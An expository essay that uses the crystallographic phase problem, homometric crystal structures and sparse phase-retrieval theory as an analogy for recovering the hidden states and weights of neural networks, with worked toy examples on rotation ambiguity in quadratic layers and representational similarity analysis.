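# The crystallographic phase problem as an analogy for recovering the hidden state of neural networks

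## What diffraction measures, and what can be observed of a neural network

X-ray crystallography is the standard method for finding the positions of atoms in a solid. An experimenter sends a beam of X-rays through a crystal, records the resulting pattern of spots, and uses it to compute a three-dimensional map of the crystal's electrons. The computation requires the amplitude and phase of the scattered wave at each spot. The amplitude is the wave's strength, and the phase is how far its crests run ahead of or behind those of the other waves. The detector records only the amplitude. The missing phase information is known as the phase problem, and crystallographers have developed many methods for recovering it.

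Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the systems behind today's language models, have a task that sounds similar. They have some measurements of a network and want to infer the rest of what happens inside it. How similar the two tasks are depends on what each measurement leaves out. Crystals are the easier case to start with because the information lost in diffraction can be described exactly.

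### How a crystal scatters a beam

A crystal consists of one small block of atoms, the unit cell, repeated over and over in three directions. When X-rays enter it, the electrons scatter them, and every cell sends out the same faint waves. In most directions the waves from different cells cancel. In certain directions they arrive in step and reinforce each other, and a bright spot appears on the detector. Crystallographers call each of these diffracted beams a reflection and label it with three whole numbers, h, k and l, which pick out a family of parallel planes running through the cell. Beams of electrons and neutrons raise the same difficulty: as Li, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Generative crystallographic phasing through invariant relationships*, point out, detectors record intensities for all three and phases for none. (An electron beam responds to the electric potential in the crystal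 rather than to the density of electrons, but the sums have the same form.)

A complex number called the structure factor describes each reflection. One can picture it as an arrow, whose length is the wave's amplitude and whose direction is its phase. Every atom in the cell contributes a small arrow of its own. The length of the small arrow is the atom's scattering strength f, roughly its number of electrons, and its direction depends on where the atom sits along the wave. In one dimension, with atom j at a fraction x_j of the way across the cell,

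F(h) = Σ f_j · exp(2πi·h·x_j),

where the sum runs over all the atoms. Weirich (2026), in *Graphical Fourier-coefficient analysis as a paper-based method for teaching structure factors*, splits this into a cosine sum A and a sine sum B that students can read off printed curves. The amplitude is then √(A² + B²), and the phase is the direction of the arrow with components A and B.

One of Weirich's examples dates back to the first crystal structures. In 1913 W. L. Bragg found that potassium chloride lacks a prominent reflection that rock salt (sodium chloride) has, although the two crystals have the same arrangement of atoms. For that reflection, the metal ions sit on the crests of the wave and the chloride ions sit in its troughs, so their contributions have opposite signs. Potassium and chloride ions have 18 electrons each, so their contributions cancel. A sodium ion has only 10, which leaves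 a net contribution of 8 electrons from the chloride and gives the structure factor a phase of 180°. A detector measures only the size of this difference, so it would record the same intensity if the metal ion had 26 electrons, although the phase would then be 0°.

### From waves to a map

Going back from the waves to the crystal takes one more sum. Each reflection stands for a ripple of density running through the whole cell. The amplitude sets the height of the ripple and the phase sets where its crests fall. Adding up all the ripples gives the electron density map:

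density at (x, y, z) = (1/V) Σ |F(hkl)| · cos(2π(hx + ky + lz) − φ(hkl)),

where V is the volume of the cell and φ is the phase. This is the Fourier sum. Taylor (2010), in *Introduction to phasing*, a guide for biologists new to the field, sets out what the experiment provides towards it. The detector measures intensities, and the square root of an intensity gives the amplitude up to a scale factor. The phases drop out, because the squared length of an arrow is the same whichever way it points.

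A microscope avoids this problem because its lens recombines the scattered waves with their phases intact. *Facing the phase problem* (Hendrickson, 2023) explains that no such lens exists for hard X-rays, so the detector records the scattered waves before they are recombined. The missing phases hardly mattered at first. The Braggs solved rock salt and diamond without considering phases, because symmetry fixes every atomic position in those crystals. Pyrite has one free parameter, which Bragg found by calculating intensities for alternative models and comparing them with the measured ones. This kind of trial and error gets harder with each additional parameter. In 1934, when Arthur Patterson introduced the phase-free map described below, he called the determination of phases the central problem of X-ray crystal analysis.

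Every atom contributes to every reflection. *Introduction to molecular replacement* singles this out as the key point in its review of the basic equations. Crystallographers therefore cannot place the atoms one at a time by working through the pattern reflection by reflection.

### A cell with four sites

A one-dimensional toy crystal illustrates the loss. Its cell has four equally spaced sites with density (3, 1, 0, 0), which represents a heavy atom on the first site, a light one on the second, and nothing on the other two. The cell has four structure factors.

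| h | Structure factor | Amplitude | Phase | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0° | 16 |
| 1 | 3 + i | 3.16 | 18.4° | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0° | 4 |
| 3 | 3 − i | 3.16 | −18.4° | 10 |

Given both the amplitudes and the phases, the Fourier sum recovers the crystal exactly. At the second site, for example, the four ripples contribute 4, 1, −2 and 1, which add up to 4. Dividing by the number of sites gives the correct density of 1.

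An experimenter has only the last column. Taking square roots recovers the amplitudes 4, 3.16, 2 and 3.16. If the experimenter then guesses that every phase is zero, the Fourier sum gives (3.08, 0.50, −0.08, 0.50). The heavy atom is still at the first site, but the light atom has split into two equal halves, one on either side of it. This is because a ripple with zero phase has a crest at the first site and is symmetric about it. Any sum of such ripples is also symmetric, so with every phase set to zero, no choice of amplitudes could put the light atom on one side only.

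This false map comes from small phase errors, 18.4° on two of the four reflections. In this cell, the measurement lost the phase for h = 1 and the sign of the structure factor for h = 2. That structure factor is a real number that could have been 2 or −2. The phase for h = 3 is always the negative of the phase for h = 1 because density is real, and the structure factor for h = 0 is positive because it is the total density.

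The false map has a density of −0.08 on the third site. Electron density cannot be negative, so the experimenter can tell that the guess is wrong without knowing the right answer.

### The map that needs no phases

The autocorrelation of the density, which crystallographers call the Patterson function, can be calculated from the intensities without guessing the phases. Its value at each shift u is the sum of the site-by-site products of the density and a copy shifted by u. It has a peak wherever the shift carries one atom onto another, so it maps the vectors between pairs of atoms rather than the atoms themselves.

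The autocorrelation of the four-site cell is (10, 3, 0, 3). Because the crystal repeats, an atom shifted off one end of the cell comes back at the other. With no shift, each atom lines up with itself, giving 3² + 1² = 10. A shift of one site in either direction lines up the heavy atom with the light one, giving 3 × 1 = 3. A shift of two sites lines up no atoms, giving 0.

The same four numbers can be calculated directly from the intensities. *Deconvoluting Patterson* (Rupp, 2025) derives this for students from the standard theorem that the autocorrelation is the Fourier sum of the squared amplitudes. Multiplying a structure factor by its complex conjugate gives its squared amplitude and removes the phase. Putting 16, 10, 4 and 10 into the sum in place of the structure factors gives (10, 3, 0, 3).

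In a cell this small, the autocorrelation is enough to solve the structure. Density cannot be negative, so the zero in third place means that no two occupied sites lie two steps apart. At most two sites can therefore be occupied, and they must be adjacent. Their densities have a product of 3 and squares that sum to 10, so they must be 3 and 1. The intensities do not determine where in the cell the pair sits or which of the two atoms comes first, and no diffraction pattern of this kind can.

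The autocorrelation of a real crystal is much harder to interpret. Rupp counts N² peaks for a cell with N atoms. N of these fall at zero shift, and the other N(N − 1), or 999,000 for a cell with a thousand atoms, crowd into a map the same size as the original, each about twice as broad as an atom's own peak. Crystallographers therefore use the autocorrelation mostly to find a few heavy atoms in a large structure, or to work out how a molecule of known shape sits in a new crystal.

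### How much the phases matter

In a standard demonstration from signal processing, Oppenheim and Lim (1981), in *The Importance of Phase in Signals*, computed the Fourier transforms of two photographs and swapped the amplitudes, leaving the phases in place. Each resulting picture looked like the photograph that had supplied its phases. Hybrids of recorded sentences also most closely resembled the sentence that had supplied their phases, and a sentence became unintelligible when all its phases were set to zero.

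Oppenheim and Lim credit an earlier crystallographic experiment by R. Srinivasan, who in 1961 combined the phases of one crystal, a salt of the amino acid tyrosine, with the amplitudes of a completely different structure. The resulting map showed atoms close to the tyrosine positions. Most crystallographers meet Kevin Cowtan's version as students. It combines the amplitudes from a picture of a duck with the phases from a picture of a cat, and the result is a picture of a cat. Taylor reproduces this example. In *Non-Iterative Phase Retrieval With Cascaded Neural Networks*, Uelwer, Hoffmann and Harmeling (2021) ran a harsher test. Replacing an image's phases with random numbers destroyed the image, while replacing its amplitudes only added some cloudy patches.

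The likely reason is that phases record location. Moving an object sideways changes every phase in a regular way and leaves every amplitude unchanged, and people recognise pictures largely by where the edges and points are. Oppenheim and Lim offer this as one of several justifications, none of which they consider general or conclusive by itself. Another is a calculation by Pearlman and Gray for random signals, in which a phase needs about 1.37 more bits than an amplitude for the same overall distortion. This difference is much smaller than the cat example suggests.

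The four-site cell supports the same conclusion. If we keep the correct phases and replace every amplitude with the average, 3.08, the map becomes (3.00, 0.49, 0.08, −0.49), with the light atom too faint but on the correct side. The total squared error is 0.51, the same to two decimals as for the zero-phase map, so the correct phases improve location here but not overall accuracy.

The rule also fails for some objects. A cell with density (3, 1, 0, 1) has structure factors 5, 3, 1 and 3, all positive, so guessing that every phase is zero is exactly right. Discarding its amplitudes leaves a single spike on the first site. Photographs and molecules are seldom like this. Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues (1979) describe an ordinary picture rebuilt from amplitudes alone as a small bright region on a dark background, with no resemblance to the original, and one rebuilt from phases alone as a noisy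 copy with its fine detail exaggerated.

### What there is to measure in a network

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes the new list to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers passed between layers, called activations, vary with the input. The hidden state is the full list of activations at one layer for one input. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a collection of papers by interpretability researchers at the AI company Anthropic, compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the contents of the computer's memory while the program runs.

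A language model's input is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its last layer produces a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function then raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which turns the logits into probabilities.

A small example network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two possible tokens. The first neuron subtracts the second input from the first, the second neuron does the reverse, and both replace a negative result with zero. For the input (2, 1), the hidden state is (1, 0). The logit for token A is twice the first activation plus the second, and the logit for token B is three times the second. The logits are therefore 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

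What an investigator can learn from this depends on the access available, and it helps to separate three levels.

At the lowest level, an investigator sees only outputs, like anyone who uses a commercial model over the internet, sending in text and getting back text, or sometimes probabilities or logits. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) likens this style of research to behavioural psychology. In the toy network, an investigator can work out from the two probabilities only that the logits differ by 2. Even knowing the output weights, they could not distinguish the hidden state (1, 0) from (2, 1) or (3, 2), all of which give 0.88 and 0.12. They could do so with the logits, because token B's score of 0 means the second activation must be 0, and token A's score of 2 then means the first must be 1. A small change in what the provider releases can therefore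 determine whether an investigator can tell such states apart.

An investigator may instead have some of the activations, perhaps from one layer or a sample of neurons, but not the weights that produced them. Neuroscientists with electrodes in a brain are in much the same position. The missing information may be the unrecorded neurons, the connections between the recorded ones, or something lost in the network before the recording point. In the toy network, the second neuron's activation is 0 because the cut-off replaced a value of −1, but it would also be 0 if that value had been −5.

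The highest level is full access to every weight, and to every activation for any input the investigator tries. Developers have this for their own models, and so does anyone who downloads a model with published weights. A crystallographer in the same position would already have the phases and the finished map. Large models remain hard to understand even for people with full access, as the Quanta article describes. They have trouble interpreting the numbers, and better measurements would not help with that.

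The missing phases in crystallography are an unusually well-defined gap. The investigator has a formula that would give the electron density if the phases were known, knows exactly which numbers are missing, and can test any proposed structure by computing its intensities and comparing them with the measured ones. Full access to a network leaves no gap of this kind. The two lower levels of access can leave one, but they can also leave gaps that are far less well defined, where the investigator does not even know how many layers the network has.

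### Partial versions of the comparison

Several authors have made parts of this comparison. *Learning Without Loss* (2019), by the physicist Veit Elser, trains networks with a method that has worked very well for recovering phases, in which each step makes the smallest change that satisfies some constraint. The method treats the weights, the inputs to each neuron and the sum that the neuron computes as unknowns to adjust together. *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (Elser and Lal, 2026) extends the approach to networks in which every neuron's value is strictly +1 or −1. Both papers aim to build a network that fits some data, not to discover what an existing network does. A LessWrong essay, *Crystals in NNs technical companion piece*, compares learning to crystallisation, the process by which disordered atoms settle into a regular pattern, but does not discuss measurement.

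The closest match is exact, though for a very small network. The tutorial *Phase Retrieval* (2022), by Dong and colleagues, shows that recovering a signal from intensities is the same problem as training a single-layer network whose activation function squares its input, with the unknown signal as the weights. For the four-site cell, the network is one neuron with weights (3, 1, 0, 0) that outputs the squared size of its weighted sum. When the input is the wave for h = 1, which has the values (1, i, −1, −i) on the four sites, the weighted sum is 3 + i and the output is 10, the intensity of that reflection. The other three waves give 16, 4 and 10.

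The match is exact only while the inputs are those four waves. A crystallographer is limited to the waves that the crystal's geometry allows, but someone with access to the neuron can usually give it any input. The input (1, 0, 0, 0) gives 9, so the first weight is 3 or −3. The input (0, 1, 0, 0) gives 1, so the second weight is 1 or −1, and the same test at the other two sites gives 0. The input (1, 1, 0, 0) gives 16, so the first two weights have the same sign, since opposite signs would have given 4. These five inputs recover all four weights, except for an overall sign, without the investigator having to find any phases.

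## Different crystals with the same diffraction pattern

The squaring neuron's weights could be recovered except for an overall sign, which does not matter because the neuron gives the same output either way. Diffraction intensities also leave a few harmless details undetermined. But sometimes two crystals with quite different arrangements of atoms give exactly the same intensities, and then no computation on those intensities can determine which crystal was in the beam.

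### Harmless ambiguities

Three changes to a crystal leave every intensity unchanged. Sliding the whole pattern along the cell shifts each phase by an angle proportional to h. Reversing the pattern flips the sign of every phase. Multiplying every density by −1 adds 180° to every phase. *Toward a mathematical theory of the crystallographic phase retrieval problem* (Bendory and Edidin, 2020) calls these the intrinsic symmetries of the problem, and most other authors call them trivial ambiguities. Mathematicians call a solution unique if it is unique apart from these three changes, a convention that *Phase Retrieval for Sparse Signals* (Ranieri, Chebira and colleagues, 2013) states explicitly. The eight possible versions of the four-site cell, with the heavy atom on any site and the light atom on either side of it, therefore count as one structure.

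The first and last of these don't matter to crystallographers, because the position of the origin is only a convention and electron density cannot be negative. Reversal can matter in three dimensions, because it turns a left-handed molecule into a right-handed one. International Tables for Crystallography's *Homometric structures and the uniqueness of structure solutions; enantiomorphic solutions* (2006) lists the ways of choosing between mirror images. Usually the crystal contains something of known handedness, such as the amino acids in a protein, which identifies the correct image. Otherwise the experimenter needs anomalous scattering, an extra phase shift that some atoms give to the wave, which can make the intensities of the two mirror images differ.

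### Two crystals on a ring of eight sites

Bendory and Edidin also give a small example of an ambiguity that is not harmless. The cell has eight equally spaced sites, numbered 0 to 7, and four identical atoms of density 1. The crystal repeats, so site 7 is next to site 0 and the sites can be drawn as a ring. In the "two-pair" crystal, the atoms are at sites 0, 1, 3 and 4. In the "three-and-one" crystal, they are at sites 0, 1, 2 and 5.

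Going round the ring, the gaps between neighbouring atoms are 1, 2, 1, 4 in the two-pair crystal and 1, 1, 3, 3 in the three-and-one crystal. Sliding a crystal only changes where the list of gaps starts, and reversing it only reverses the list. Neither can turn a gap of 4 into a gap of 3, so these are different structures. Their structure factors are:

| h | Two-pair (0, 1, 3, 4) | Three-and-one (0, 1, 2, 5) | Intensity of both |
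|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.41i | 1 + i | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2i | 4 |
| 3 | 1.41i | 1 − i | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For h = 1, an atom's arrow turns by 45° for each site along the ring. In the two-pair crystal, the arrows for sites 0 and 4 cancel, and those for sites 1 and 3 add up to i√2. In the three-and-one crystal, the arrows for sites 1 and 5 cancel, and those for sites 0 and 2 add up to 1 + i. Both totals have length √2, so the intensity is 2 for both crystals. The intensities at orders 5, 6 and 7 equal those at orders 3, 2 and 1.

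The crystals must also have the same autocorrelation, which we can check by counting pairs of atoms. Each crystal has two pairs one site apart, one pair two sites apart, two pairs three sites apart and one pair four sites apart.

The reason the patterns match is easier to see if we slide the two-pair crystal back two sites, to 6, 7, 1 and 2, and the three-and-one crystal back one site, to 7, 0, 1 and 4. Both now have atoms at sites 1 and 7. The remaining two atoms sit opposite each other on the ring, at sites 2 and 6 in the two-pair crystal and at 0 and 4 in the three-and-one crystal. These opposite pairs cancel in every odd order and contribute equally for h = 0 and h = 4. For h = 2, the atoms at sites 1 and 7 cancel each other, so the opposite pair supplies the whole structure factor, which is −2 in the two-pair crystal and 2 in the three-and-one crystal. After the slide, the structure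 factors differ only in this sign, which the detector does not record.

In the four-site cell, a wrong guess about the phases gave a negative density, which exposed the mistake. Here, both crystals have positive density and the same number of identical atoms, so an experimenter who checked all of these properties would accept either.

### From bixbyite to the databases

Linus Pauling and M. D. Shappell encountered this problem with bixbyite, an oxide of manganese and iron whose unit cell holds 32 metal atoms. In *The Crystal Structure of Bixbyite and the C-Modification of the Sesquioxides* (1930), they placed eight of these atoms at fixed positions and found that the positions of the other 24 depended on a single number, u. The diffraction intensities showed that the magnitude of u was 0.030 but did not determine its sign, and the two signs correspond to arrangements that cannot be made to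 coincide.

Pauling and Shappell chose between the two arrangements by considering where the oxygen atoms could fit. With u = 0.030, any placement put some atoms implausibly close together. With u = −0.030, every metal atom could have six oxygen neighbours at 2.01 Å, and the intensities calculated from this structure agreed almost completely with the observed ones. The rejected arrangement was close to one that the crystallographer W. Zachariasen had already published. The ambiguity concerned only the metal atoms, so knowing the oxygen positions would have resolved it, but Pauling and Shappell could not determine those positions rigorously from the X-ray data.

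Patterson, who invented the autocorrelation map, pointed out in *Homometric Structures* (1939) that the two bixbyite arrangements have identical sets of interatomic distances. He called such structures homometric, from the Greek for "same distance". According to the International Tables, he spent a great deal of time studying how often they occur, and in 1944 he published algebraic methods for finding them among points on a line or a ring.

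Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Can single crystal X-ray diffraction determine a structure uniquely?*, searched a database of known inorganic crystals for structures that share a diffraction pattern with a different structure. Their program looked for ways to move part of a structure while preserving the distances between its atoms, then checked whether the result gave the same single-crystal pattern. Of 139,184 structures, 31 (about one in 4,500) had such a "sister". When the program treated all the atoms in each structure as the same element, the number rose to 946. The method finds only one kind of sister, so both figures are lower bounds.

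Some of the sisters differ only slightly, but others have different chemistry. In strontium palladium fluoride, moving all the fluorine atoms by a quarter of the cell changes each palladium atom's surroundings from a flat square to a tetrahedron but leaves every intensity the same. As on the eight-site ring, the reason is often that the atoms that move and the atoms that stay contribute to different reflections, so the move changes some phases but no amplitudes. Palladium's surroundings are usually square, so a chemist would know which structure to believe. Shen and colleagues are more worried about the early stages of solving a structure, when, as with bixbyite, the model contains only heavy atoms and a wrong choice can prevent the other atoms from ever being found.

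### Counting unknowns against measurements

Such cases seem to be rare, and comparing the number of unknowns with the number of measurements begins to explain why. A ring of N sites, with N even, has N unknown densities. The intensities for h = 0 to h = N/2 are independent and the rest repeat them, so there are N/2 + 1 measurements. Eight sites therefore give eight unknowns and five measurements. Without other information, any choice of phases for orders 1, 2 and 3 gives a Fourier sum with the right intensities, so there are infinitely many solutions.

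Now suppose that only K of the N sites hold atoms. If the experimenter knows which ones, there are K unknowns, so four atoms on eight sites give four unknowns and five measurements. If the experimenter doesn't know which sites are occupied, there are 70 ways to choose four sites out of eight. Each choice still gives five equations in four unknowns, and a wrong choice will usually have no solution. Bendory and Edidin prove that when K is greater than N/2 + 1, the intensities cannot determine a typical set of densities, even if the occupied sites are known.

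The phase problem is harder for crystals because they repeat. Ranieri and colleagues note that a crystal provides only half as many samples in each dimension as are needed to compute the full autocorrelation of a single unit cell. The missing samples would distinguish the two eight-site arrangements. Halfway between h = 0 and h = 1, a single cell would give an intensity of 10.6 for the two-pair arrangement and 9.1 for the three-and-one arrangement, but a large crystal scatters almost nothing in that direction.

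Even a single object's diffraction pattern may not determine its structure. In *Fourier Phase Retrieval*, Bendory, Beinert and Eldar (2017) explain that a one-dimensional object N sites long can have up to 2^(N−2) different solutions, and that requiring the density to be non-negative does not guarantee a single one. Knowing that the object consists of a few separate atoms helps much more. If no two pairs of atoms have the same separation, the intensities determine the structure, except possibly when there are six atoms of equal density. *Homometry in the light of coherent beams* (2013) gives an example of this exception, with atoms at 0, 1, 4, 10, 12 and 17 in one set and at 0, 1, 8, 11, 13 and 17 in the other. Both sets have the same fifteen separations, all different.

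### Almost every crystal

Bendory and Edidin conjecture that, for crystals, the count is nearly sufficient. If atoms occupy at most half the sites, the intensities should determine a generic signal, apart from the trivial ambiguities. "Signal" means the list of densities. "Generic" means that the statement may fail for special values, but these are so rare that densities drawn at random from a continuous range would avoid them with probability one.

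The conjecture's only condition is that there are more different distances between occupied sites, counting zero, than atoms. Atoms at sites 0, 1, 4 and 5 on the eight-site ring don't meet it, because there are four atoms and only four distances (0, 1, 3 and 4). Bendory and Edidin give a formula that turns almost any densities on these sites into different ones with the same intensities. For example, densities of 1, 1, 1 and 3 become 2, 0, 2 and 2, so a crystal with four atoms has the same diffraction pattern as a crystal with three. Such failures look unusual, since the condition held in all 40,000 random trials with 5 to 40 atoms on 500 sites.

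The eight-site pair passes the test, with four atoms and five distances, and fills exactly half the sites. The conjecture doesn't apply to it because its atoms all have equal densities, which are special values. Changing the density of one atom is enough to stop the diffraction patterns from matching. If the atom at site 0 of the two-pair crystal has a density of 2, the squares of the densities add up to 7, and the products of the pairs at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 add up to 3, 1, 3 and 2 respectively.

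No densities a, b, c and d at sites 0, 1, 2 and 5 can give the same totals. Distance 1 would require b(a + c) = 3 and distance 3 would require d(a + c) = 3, so b = d. Distance 4 would require bd = 2, so b² and d² would both be 2, and (a + c)² would be 4.5. Distance 2 would require ac = 1, so a² + c² = 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. The squares of the four densities would then add up to 6.5 instead of the required 7.

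This is less reassuring for real crystals, because their atoms are not generic. All carbon atoms, for example, have the same number of electrons. Bendory and Edidin list the case of a few fixed atom types among the problems that a full theory would still have to solve. The database search also suggests that identical atoms are a problem, since ignoring the differences between elements made sisters about thirty times as common. However, Bendory and Edidin quote Veit Elser's estimate that atoms in a protein crystal occupy only about 1% of the sites, far below one half.

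Nobody has proved the conjecture for atoms on sites, but *The Generic Crystallographic Phase Retrieval Problem* (Edidin and Suresh, 2023) proves a similar statement for a different kind of sparse signal. Any density on N sites is a weighted sum of N basic patterns. The paper uses a generic set of patterns, with no special relations among them, rather than one pattern for each site. The intensities then determine almost every signal that uses at most about N/2 of the patterns, and every signal that uses fewer than about N/4.

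In both cases only the overall sign remains unknown. Sliding and reversal are no longer ambiguities, because a signal made of a few generic patterns usually needs many more of them after it has moved. For atoms on sites these ambiguities remain, since a moved atom is still one atom. Edidin and Suresh point out that the guarantee for all values cannot carry over to atoms either, because homometric sets of equal atoms exist. For example, the two six-atom sets described above give identical intensities on a ring of 40 sites, though each fills well under a quarter of the sites.

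### Nearly equal intensities

All of these results assume perfect measurements. With noisy data, an experimenter could pick the wrong structure even though the solution may be unique in principle. Avoiding this requires stability, which means that crystals with nearly the same intensities must be nearly the same crystal. Shen and colleagues found a case where stability fails. The database contains two structures for strontium chromium fluoride, one with chromium in a flat square of fluorine atoms and one with it in a tetrahedron. Their diffraction patterns would be identical if the fluorine atoms sat at 0.125 of the cell, but they sit at 0.124. Most reflections still fit both structures, and the three differences that Shen and colleagues give as examples are 3.1%, 9.5% and 16.2%.

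Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability of Sparse Crystallographic Phase Retrieval*, measure stability by a number L for which

distance between two signals ≤ L × distance between their intensities.

A small L means that errors in the data have little effect on the recovered signal. Stability is local if the inequality holds for signals close to the true one, and global if it holds across a whole class of signals. Zhang and Zhang randomly choose which sites may hold atoms. They prove that recovery is locally stable with high probability, with an explicit bound on L, if the number of allowed sites is at most of the order of √N and the atoms fill a fixed share of them. The bound gets worse when the weakest atom is much weaker than the strongest.

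The proof uses pairs of atoms whose separation no other pair shares. For such a pair, the autocorrelation directly gives the product of the two densities. If all three pairs among atoms with densities a, b and c have unique separations, the autocorrelation gives ab, bc and ac. Then a² = ab × ac / bc, and small errors in the products cause only small errors in a. This works as long as most pairs have a unique separation. A set of t sites has about t²/2 pairs, and there are about N/2 possible separations, so at t = √N there is already one pair per separation on average. In Zhang and Zhang's simulations, the bound never held for t above √N.

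Stability itself probably holds well beyond √N sites. In tests on grids of 400 to 1,600 sites, every random choice of up to about half the sites was locally stable at the signal they tried, but they have no proof for this range. Sizes beyond √N matter for proteins because, on a grid of a million sites, √N is 1,000 but 1% occupancy would mean 10,000 atoms. By a weaker theorem that applies well beyond √N, almost every signal is locally stable for most random choices of sites. But the theorem gives no upper bound on L, and it requires the share of allowed sites to shrink towards zero as the grid grows, so it does not cover a fixed occupancy such as 1%.

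Requiring the density to be non-negative makes the local result global. Zhang and Zhang show that the difference between two signals' autocorrelations depends only on the signals' difference and average. If the average is well behaved, two signals that are far apart cannot have nearly equal intensities. When negative values are allowed, the average can be zero, as it is for a signal and its negative, which have identical intensities. Non-negative densities cannot cancel, so every atom in either signal appears in the average with at least half its density. The local argument therefore works at the average of any two signals in the class, however far apart they are.

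The theorem assumes that the allowed sites are known, but a crystallographer who has only the intensities does not know them. It also does not exclude the eight-site pair of crystals, both of which are non-negative, because the two crystals together use sites 0 to 5 and every separation among those six sites occurs in at least two pairs of sites.

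## Measurements of a network that lose signs or rotations

A diffraction experiment cannot distinguish the two eight-site crystals because squaring a structure factor removes its sign. A neural network loses signs in the same way if its neurons square their weighted sums. When several such neurons feed into one output, an investigator who sees only that output cannot distinguish the true hidden state from any rotation of it.

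### Neurons that square and add

Suppose a layer has weights W, a table with one row for each neuron. For an input x, the hidden state is the list of weighted sums, Wx. The network squares each entry and outputs the total:

output = |Wx|² = xᵀ(WᵀW)x,

where ᵀ means swapping a table's rows and columns. The weights enter this formula only through the product WᵀW, so two networks with the same product give the same output for every input.

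For example, suppose two networks each output the squared length of their hidden state. The first copies its two inputs into two neurons, so W is the identity matrix, and the second rotates the input by 45°. For the input (1, 0), the hidden states are (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), and both outputs are 1. For the input (2, 1), the hidden states are (2, 1) and (0.71, 2.12), and both outputs are 5. The networks agree on every input because rotating a vector doesn't change its length.

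An investigator who can choose the inputs can still work out all of WᵀW. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give its diagonal entries, and (1, 1) then gives the off-diagonal entry. The inner product of the hidden states for any two inputs x and y is xᵀ(WᵀW)y, so the investigator knows the length of every hidden state and the angle between any two, but not what any single neuron does. The input (1, 0) activates one neuron in the first network and both neurons equally in the second, but no test of the outputs can distinguish the two networks.

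With one neuron, the hidden state is a single number, and flipping its sign is the only change that preserves its size. If the weights are complex, its phase can also change by any angle. Recovering the number from its size is the phase retrieval problem, as it was for the squaring neuron whose weights were the densities of the four-site cell.

The tutorial *Phase Retrieval* suggests avoiding the undetermined overall phase by estimating the products of pairs of entries in the signal instead of the entries themselves. Rotating every entry by the same angle doesn't change these products (with complex numbers, one member of each pair is conjugated). Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, take the same approach to layers with many squared neurons. They aim to recover WᵀW, up to a scale factor, rather than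 the individual weights, because many sets of weights give the same outputs.

### How many examples the weights require

Theorists usually study this problem with a "teacher" network that has unknown random weights and labels random inputs, and a "student" network of the same design that tries to reproduce the labels. Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, summarise the results for one squared neuron with a large number d of real weights. An estimate can start to beat a random guess at about d/2 examples. About d examples determine the weights exactly, apart from the overall sign, but a standard efficient algorithm needs about 1.13d to find them. Guaranteeing recovery of every possible signal, rather than a typical one, requires more data, and for complex signals 4d − 4 generic measurements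 are enough.

Maillard and colleagues' own result is for a layer with m neurons, where m and d are both large. If m is at most d, noiseless recovery of WᵀW becomes possible at about

md − m²/2

examples. They point out that this matches a simple count of the unknowns. The layer has md weights, but describing a rotation of m neurons takes m(m − 1)/2 numbers, which have no effect on the output. With 100 inputs and 50 neurons, there are 5,000 weights and 1,225 numbers for the rotation, leaving 3,775 to find. The formula gives 3,750, and the small difference becomes negligible as the network grows. Once there are at least as many neurons as inputs, the requirement stays at d²/2, which is about the number of independent entries in WᵀW.

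The calculation used methods from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous. *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing* (2025) later proved the formula for the lowest achievable error in a version of the problem with noise added to the output.

Other activation functions can remove the rotation ambiguity. Suppose the two example networks apply ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero, and add the results without squaring them. For the input (1, 0), the first network now outputs 1 and the second outputs 1.41. Methods for extracting the weights of ReLU networks therefore have to find the sign of each neuron, but not a rotation that mixes the neurons.

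This difference may not help until there is more data. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) splits the teacher's function into linear, quadratic and higher-order terms. Below a critical number of examples, the best possible student only learns combinations of the teacher's neurons, and behaves like a network of squared neurons. Above it, individual student neurons begin to match individual teacher neurons, starting with those with the largest output weights. This matching, which Barbier and colleagues call specialisation, cannot happen in a purely quadratic network with random Gaussian weights, however much data the student has.

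Training algorithms can also fail to find a solution even when the data determine it. Barbier and colleagues argue that, for many teachers, the time needed to reach specialisation grows exponentially with the number of inputs. In their experiments, the algorithms often got stuck at the quadratic approximation, particularly when the teacher's output weights could take only a few discrete values.

### Comparing networks through inner products

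Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a common method for comparing brains and neural networks, also loses rotations, even when the activations are recorded directly. The investigator shows both systems the same stimuli, measures how much each system's responses differ for every pair of stimuli, and compares the two tables of differences. Two brains do not have matching neurons, and neither do two networks trained from different random starts. *Representational geometry* explains that RSA removes the need to match up neurons, which can be difficult and generally requires a separate experiment.

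These tables do not depend on the rotation of the activations. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves this from the formula for the squared distance between the responses to stimuli a and b,

distance² = K_aa + K_bb − 2K_ab,

where K_ab is the inner product of the two responses. The full table K is the Gram matrix. RSA then usually keeps only the rank order of the distances, which loses a little more. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the Gram matrices themselves, after subtracting the average response. As *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes, its score is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices when each is treated as one long vector. Rotating either system's activations, or multiplying them all by a constant, does not change the score.

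Two sets of activations with the same number of neurons and the same Gram matrix can differ only by an orthogonal transformation (a rotation, possibly combined with a mirror flip). Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) use this standard result in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*. The squared layer has the same ambiguity because its outputs also give only the inner products between hidden states.

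Whether losing the rotation matters depends on the investigator's question. Rotating the next layer's weights can compensate for a rotation, so the network can still compute the same function. But *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021) points out that a rotation generally changes what each neuron responds to. In the 45° example, a neuron that responds only to the first input becomes one that responds to both.

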